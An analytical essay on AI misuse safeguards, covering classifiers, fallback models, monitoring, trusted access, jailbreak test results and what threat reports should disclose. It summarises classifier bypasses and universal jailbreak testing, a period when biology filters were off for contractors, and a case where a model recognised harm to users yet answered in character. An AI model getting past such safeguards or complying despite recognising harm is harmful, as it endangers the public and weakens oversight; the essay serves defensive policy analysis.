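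A failure of these safeguards could be serious. Anthropic thinks that without them, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the model's September successor, scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. Biology experts planned hypothetical attacks with an early version that had its refusals removed. Their median rating for its help was two out of four, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. None thought it matched a world-leading specialist.

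### How the layers work

Developers start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This requires no extra system and no knowledge of the user, but the model has to judge requests from a conversation that the user controls. Even when it recognises harm, it may still answer. In a few of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm to users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, but Claude stayed in character and answered. Newer models aren't always better at refusing. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

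Classifiers add a separate check on both requests and answers, so someone who talks the model into cooperating still has to get past another system. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The rules allow Claude, for instance, to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Many techniques for getting past a classifier only partly work, so the user reaches the material in the margin but not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

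When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers instead, and the user is told. A false alarm then inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can use a stricter classifier. But the protection is only as good as the weaker model's own safeguards. By August, Fable 5 was passing blocked biology requests to Opus 5, the model that had drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour.

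Account-level monitoring looks for patterns that no single request reveals. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including use through other companies' platforms. This removes the cover that zero data retention gave the virologists' platform, but only on those models. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, so someone investigating a six-month biology project might be able to read only the last month of requests.

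Monitoring also makes it harder to keep trying until a request gets through, so a classifier and bans can achieve more together than either could alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each new wording is an independent chance to get past it. Someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each blocked request also carries a 10% chance of an immediate ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned falls to about 9%, however many wordings they are willing to try. Someone who can easily open new accounts would have a better chance.

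### What testers found

Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that make a model respond as if it had no safeguards. A person working on a long project needs many answers, and with a universal jailbreak they would have to defeat the safeguards only once.

Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cyber safeguards, and it imposed export controls on both models. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier.

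Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also says that researchers at the US government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though the government had evidently been less sure in June.

The table lists the main published results for Fable 5, most of them from Anthropic. The last result comes from a small unofficial test in which seconds0 sent the model ordinary academic questions soon after its release.

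| What was tested | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws | None in over 1,000 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | The UK's AISI, in a brief first test | Progress towards one |
| Single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none |
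| Offensive cyber tasks | Anthropic | Fable 5 made no progress |
| The technique in Amazon's report, after the new classifier | Anthropic | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 120 harmless academic questions | seconds0 | 43 blocked |

These are good results for cyber misuse, and they appear to improve on Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. However, Anthropic had trained the new classifier specifically to block that technique, so the figure of over 99% does not show how well the classifier would block a technique nobody had reported.

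There is less published evidence for biology, where a failure could kill far more people. Anthropic's launch post gives no comparable test results for the biology classifier. When the company narrowed that classifier in August, it reported checking that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often it triggered.

Anthropic's September system card says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than having found no jailbreaks. Under a draft scale Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, severity depends on how much ability a technique unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that unlocked one dangerous answer might therefore get a fairly low rating, even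 though that answer could be enough for someone who needed help with only one difficult step.

### How many harmless requests get blocked

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the classifier was right to trigger, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or hacking.

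People who do ask about biology were blocked far more often. In seconds0's test, Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered every question. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could easily be due to chance, but the classifier clearly responded more to a question's subject than to its danger.

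Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, so that people in other fields didn't have to wait for a better classifier. The August update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, but the safeguards still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

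### What deliberate tests can and cannot measure

Deliberate tests of a filter have an advantage over disruption reports because the testers know how many attempts they made, so they can calculate how often the filter fails. The undercover tests of US airport security had the same advantage over the count of seized guns.

The 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing are a less precise measure, because they could include thousands of half-hearted attempts or a few very serious ones. The result also depends on who takes part. A criminal who had found a working technique would be unlikely to report it for a reward, and somebody good at tricking chatbots may not know enough virology to recognise a dangerous answer.

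Government testers may be a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic has given them access to classifier scores, which real attackers don't see, so they can tell how close an attempt came. In that respect their tests are harder on the safeguards than a real attack, although an attacker might have more time. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment of its own models, observes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. If so, whether a bug bounty finds any jailbreaks depends as much on the participants as on the safeguards. thezvi also doubts that AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

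A test can measure only how well a classifier stops what its developer built it to stop, and Anthropic had not built its classifiers to stop work like the toxin researchers'. Anthropic launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only recently, partly in response to cases like the rocket cell in Yemen. Even on a covered subject, developers choose which requests to block. For example, Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, which can help them repair software or attack it.

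A filter that performs well in tests can still be switched off elsewhere. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. A bug bounty on the public version of Claude could not have revealed this.

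Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message those people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring because the search covered a known and very large number of messages, although the model may have missed some misuse.

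The lapse still weakens the case for the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about. In February, it had rated the risk of its models helping people make known biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised this to low but not negligible, and said the February rating should have been the same. As thezvi suggests, someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a route that avoids them.

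### No reported misuse on the strongest models

Anthropic's September 2026 report says that only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This was presumably Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's cyber abilities.

The absence of other cases is less surprising given that the report covers activity Anthropic disrupted over nine months, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that time. Some of the activity investigated in Anthropic's earlier reports had lasted more than nine weeks. Few people could use Mythos, and Anthropic had approved most of them.

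The safeguards probably prevented some misuse. Zhipu's staff had money, skill and a strong reason to persist, and they still gave up on Fable. The fallback system could also keep cases out of the count, because if a hacker asked Fable 5 for help and Opus 4.8 answered, Anthropic might record the misuse under Opus.

But misuse may also have gone unnoticed. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. According to The Next Web, one of these was Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, which they had access to for about two weeks without any blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors may have been merely curious, and they took no customer data, but Anthropic had not noticed the unauthorised use of one of its most capable models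 before the tip.

Many people also had no need for Fable, Anthropic's best model. It adds little to a task like editing a propagandist's status report, and the Russian spies, the data thieves and the rocket cell all did a great deal of work with weaker Claude models. Subscribers had to buy credits to use Fable after 7 July, and thezvi describes its adoption as relatively low.

Short availability and easier options could explain most of the gap by themselves, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The number of malicious requests that Fable's classifiers blocked would be much more informative, because it would help show whether hackers and weapons developers had tried Fable often and got nothing useful. If they had hardly tried, the absence of cases would be little evidence of how well the model's defences work.

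Neither count would reveal misuse that both the classifiers and the investigators missed. To find it, Anthropic could search the stored conversations again with a better detector, or have testers misuse Fable without warning the investigators and see how many of the testers they catch. Most published tests measure whether the model answers a dangerous request, not whether anyone notices the person asking. It would also help to track whether people who misused Anthropic's weaker models try a better-protected one, leave for another company or give up as those models are retired.

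### Trusted access and its costs

Classifiers can't separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, because a vaccine developer and a weapons developer may ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic therefore thinks the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through trusted access, which limits them to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It would still use classifiers for the most dangerous material.

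Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers since at least 2025, when it described vetting them manually first. It looked at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic plans a similar programme for cyber work, and says that other AI companies have taken comparable steps in biology.

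Trusted access is the only one of these layers that could stop a careful planner without the company noticing anything suspicious about them. Somebody with no laboratory or employer to vouch for them would not get the strongest help with biology, even if every question they asked looked like a student's. An account ban can't do this, because the company has to notice the person first.

That protection also restricts legitimate researchers. Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design by about ten times with Mythos 5. Most outside scientists can't use it that way, and Anthropic has so far limited biologists and chemists in general to its weaker Opus models. The company acknowledges that valuable research can look dangerous. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, came from work on components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A small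 laboratory that wanted to do similar work with Fable 5 would have to join an access programme first or use a weaker model.

The burden will probably fall unevenly. A large drug company can prove who its staff are and handle the paperwork, while an independent researcher or a new university laboratory may find this much harder. Scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't apply at all, however harmless their work.

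Vetting can also fail. The contractors who used Claude without biological filters all came through outside vendors. Anthropic admits that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even an attacker with only basic technical training, and thinks such a person could probably have got a job testing its models. Checks for trusted access should be stricter, but it is easier to check where somebody works than what they intend. A scientist at a respected institute could pass every check and still be planning harm, or be working for a secret weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic would have to keep monitoring the people it had approved, looking for misuse among experts with good reasons to ask dangerous questions.

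## What a report would need to disclose

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the reports published so far, but companies already have most of the missing figures or could collect them. The table lists nine disclosures that would help a reader, a regulator or another company judge the next report. Companies have understandable reasons to withhold each of them, so an omission doesn't prove that a company is hiding a failure.

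| What to disclose | What it would show | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged and reviewed | How much suspicious activity there is, and whether staff can keep up | Users may dislike how many conversations staff read |
| Time from first harmful use to detection | Whether the company acts before the actor finishes | Long delays are embarrassing, and attackers could learn how much time they have |
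| What the actor had obtained by then | Whether the ban came in time | Lawsuits, victims' privacy, and the danger of repeating a harmful answer |
| How detection began | Whether a routine filter, a tip or luck exposed the case | The next attacker could avoid the same mistake |
| Cases that outsiders found first | Some of what the company missed | It amounts to a list of failures |
| Returns after bans | Whether bans last | A high number makes bans look useless |
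| Referrals to the authorities | What happens in the most serious cases | Users' privacy, and criticism whether the number is high or low |
| Results of planted tests | The detection rate for the kind of attempt tested | A low rate could attract attackers |
| Share of traffic that staff can't inspect | How much misuse could go unseen | Customers pay for confidentiality, and a high share looks bad |

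Some of these disclosures need careful definitions. Suppose a user asks a first dangerous question on 1 March, a filter flags the account on 1 April, and staff ban it on 1 May. The company could truthfully report that it acted within a month of the flag, but the user had the model's help for two months. Averages can also hide the worst cases. A company that catches nine users within a day and a tenth after nine months has a median delay of at most one day, so it should publish the longest delay too.

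In biology, the company usually knows what its model wrote, even if it can't see the laboratory. It could ask a specialist to grade the help, from "in any textbook" to "would save an expert months", and publish only the grade. For scams, companies often have to rely on the actor's claims. OpenAI wrote that messages from the "Date Bait" scammers suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify this. Other reports should also separate what the company's records show from what the actor claimed.

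The cases outsiders found first are the closest thing to a public count of misses. For example, if police and journalists identified 20 dangerous users in a year and the company had already flagged 12, its detection rate for that group would be 60%. That rate would leave out users nobody caught.

### Scoring two reports

The next table scores OpenAI's February 2026 report and Anthropic's September 2026 report. "Partly" means that a report gives the information for some cases but no overall figure.

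| Disclosure | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged and reviewed | No; most cases involve "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts | Partly; about 35 research efforts in one biology sweep, but not how many accounts it searched |
| Time to detection | Partly; dates for two requests in one Chinese case, but not for the ban | Partly; durations for some cases |
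| What the actor had obtained | Partly; often relies on the actor's claims | Mostly; for example, over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| How detection began | Partly; a tip from Meta in one case | Partly; a blocked request in one case, known servers in another |
| Cases outsiders found first | No total | No total |
| Returns after bans | No total | Partly; describes several returns |
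| Referrals | No total | Partly; says it shared intelligence "where appropriate" |
| Planted tests | No | No |
| Traffic staff can't inspect | No | No figure, though it describes users hidden by zero data retention |

Anthropic scores better because it describes individual cases in more depth. Neither company gives the figures that would show how well its detection works overall. Both could improve their next score by adding one line to each case study giving the dates of the first harmful request, the first flag and the ban, along with the source of that flag.

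The scores measure how informative the reports are, not how good the defences are. A company could disclose all nine items and, by doing so, show readers that its defences are weak.

### Why a total of bans isn't enough

Companies publish some totals outside their threat reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, summarised the leading developers' disclosures up to October 2025. It found that Anthropic's transparency hub gives totals for account bans for usage policy violations, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material, and requests from law enforcement. The last total covers only requests Anthropic received, so it doesn't show how often the company contacted the police about a user.

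A count of bans leaves out everyone the company missed, so it is not a detection rate. It also counts accounts rather than people. If a company banned 100,000 accounts in one half-year and 150,000 in the next, the whole increase could come from one distillation network with 50,000 accounts.

Appeals give a little information about false positives. If 5,000 of those first 100,000 users appealed and 500 won, at least 0.5% of the bans were mistakes. The real share could be much higher, because many wrongly banned users probably open another account or switch to another model instead of appealing.

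Even a detailed study may leave out the total number of banned accounts. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, but they don't say how many others it banned for the same reason. Their study would cover most of these accounts if the total were 1,000, but less than 2% if it were 50,000.

Totals would be much more useful if companies separated them by type of harm and showed what happened at each stage. Suppose a company reported that its biology filters flagged 4,000 accounts in six months, and that staff reviewed 400, banned 12 and referred three to the authorities. Readers would learn that staff hadn't reviewed 90% of the flagged accounts, though they still wouldn't know how many people planning attacks the company had missed.

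### What 40 planted attempts would show

Unlike a count of bans, a planted test measures a detection rate directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers make 40 careful attempts to get dangerous help without warning the investigators, and the company catches 30 of them. It has caught 75%. Because 40 is a small sample, the true rate for attempts like these could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of

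(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.75, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. With 400 attempts and the same success rate, it would narrow to between 71% and 79%.

Forty unplanned catches are much weaker evidence of a company's catch rate than the planted test. The company could have caught 75% of about 53 careful actors or 25% of about 160. Readers don't know how many tried, so the 40 catches fit both rates equally well. In the planted test, a company that catches 75% is about 3.5 billion times as likely to catch exactly 30 out of 40 as one that catches 25%.

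The testers would also know when they got the answer they needed. If the company caught only 18 of the 40 before then, its rate of *timely* detection would be 45%, with an interval of about 31% to 60%. For mass harm, this rate matters more than the overall detection rate.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If all 40 testers used the same cover story, the result would mostly show whether the company could see through that story. The test should therefore vary the cover story, the length of use and the way testers reach the model, including access through resellers. It should also include harmless users who ask similar questions, because a company that banned every biologist could catch all 40 testers.

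A 75% rate applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. But the company could repeat the test after each change to its defences to see whether they had improved, which it can't learn from its count of bans.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

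However, the definition covers very little of what the disruption reports contain. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases of stolen model weights, loss of control, and models deceiving their developers. A company that bans someone who was planning a biological attack doesn't have to report the case as a critical safety incident if no harm has occurred. The Tumbler Ridge shooting also fell below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

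The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

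Those requirements would cover several questions on the checklist. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, in research and in incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report them, so regulators should hear about some of the cases that companies missed. But the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports also go to regulators, not the public.

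Neither set of rules therefore gives the public a detection rate, and both mostly exclude near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because crashes are too rare to learn from alone. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic misuse, so a regulator could ask companies to report every case in which they banned someone for seeking help with a weapon of mass destruction, whether or not harm followed.

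### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could check figures that a company won't publish. Two leading developers have recently given some evaluators access, but mostly to study other problems.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors, so it shows evaluators what it can't publish. That reasoning fits misuse detection well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, so they might be able to examine its misuse detection.

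Anthropic hasn't announced a measurement of its detection rate. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture comes closest. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the work will include attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Those tests could check whether investigators notice a dangerous user, or only whether the model answers one.

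The first phase of OpenAI's embedded assessments doesn't cover misuse by customers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the initial work focuses on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them.

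One part of the programme could still be a useful precedent. OpenAI has already had METR stress-test its monitoring for misbehaving models and has provisionally agreed to another test. Outsiders could probably also test how well a company detects users who misuse its models.

Evaluators' reports can also leave out important evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides which material falls into the categories it may redact.

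OpenAI's terms are stricter in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks of access, which Transluce does not consider comparable to an employee's access. It also says that they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised.

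Transluce can, however, say publicly which access OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Auditors of misuse detection would need the same right. If a company let evaluators test only its public chatbot, for instance, readers would need to know that the detection rate didn't cover customers with zero data retention.

### Whether disclosure teaches attackers

Companies can reasonably object that attackers read these reports too. Disclosing the exact signal that exposed an operation would help the next attacker avoid detection, but disclosing the number of referrals, or the share of investigations that began with an outside tip, would not help much.

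Companies already publish some details that would help attackers much more than the totals would. OpenAI, for example, has publicly disclosed that it noticed propagandists' working hours, their writing system and the status reports they pasted into ChatGPT. Worry about helping attackers is therefore not a convincing explanation for leaving out the totals.

The objection is more persuasive for planted tests. A published detection rate of 90% might deter people planning misuse, while a rate of 20% could draw them to that company's model. The company could delay publication until it had fixed the weakness, or give a broad range instead of an exact figure. But if publication were optional, only companies with good results would publish, and readers would start to assume the others had done badly.

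Confidential reporting avoids much of this problem. A company could give its full results to a regulator or evaluator, who would publish only whether the company had met an agreed standard. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a partial model. A regulator would be more independent than that committee and could compare several companies using the same test. At present the public has neither a regulator's judgement nor most of the evidence. Confidential reporting would provide the judgement, though the public would have to trust it without seeing most of the evidence.

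Voluntary disclosure probably won't be enough, because companies can leave out the least flattering items. The June 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that model providers have the clearest information about how attackers use AI but share it only when that serves their interests. It proposes a public-interest exchange that would combine warning signs from AI developers, cloud platforms and other companies. This might reveal an attack split between several providers, each of which saw only a harmless-looking part.

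The essay also gives a reason to be careful when interpreting trends in future reports. It expects attackers to leave the big providers' services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. A company that improved its safeguards might then report fewer cases because attackers had moved where it couldn't see them.

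Investigators can still learn about some of those attackers from the malware and logs they leave behind, and the essay suggests using decoy systems to attract AI-run attacks and study them. These methods are much less useful for biology, because someone who planned a biological attack with a model on their own computer would leave no malware to examine.
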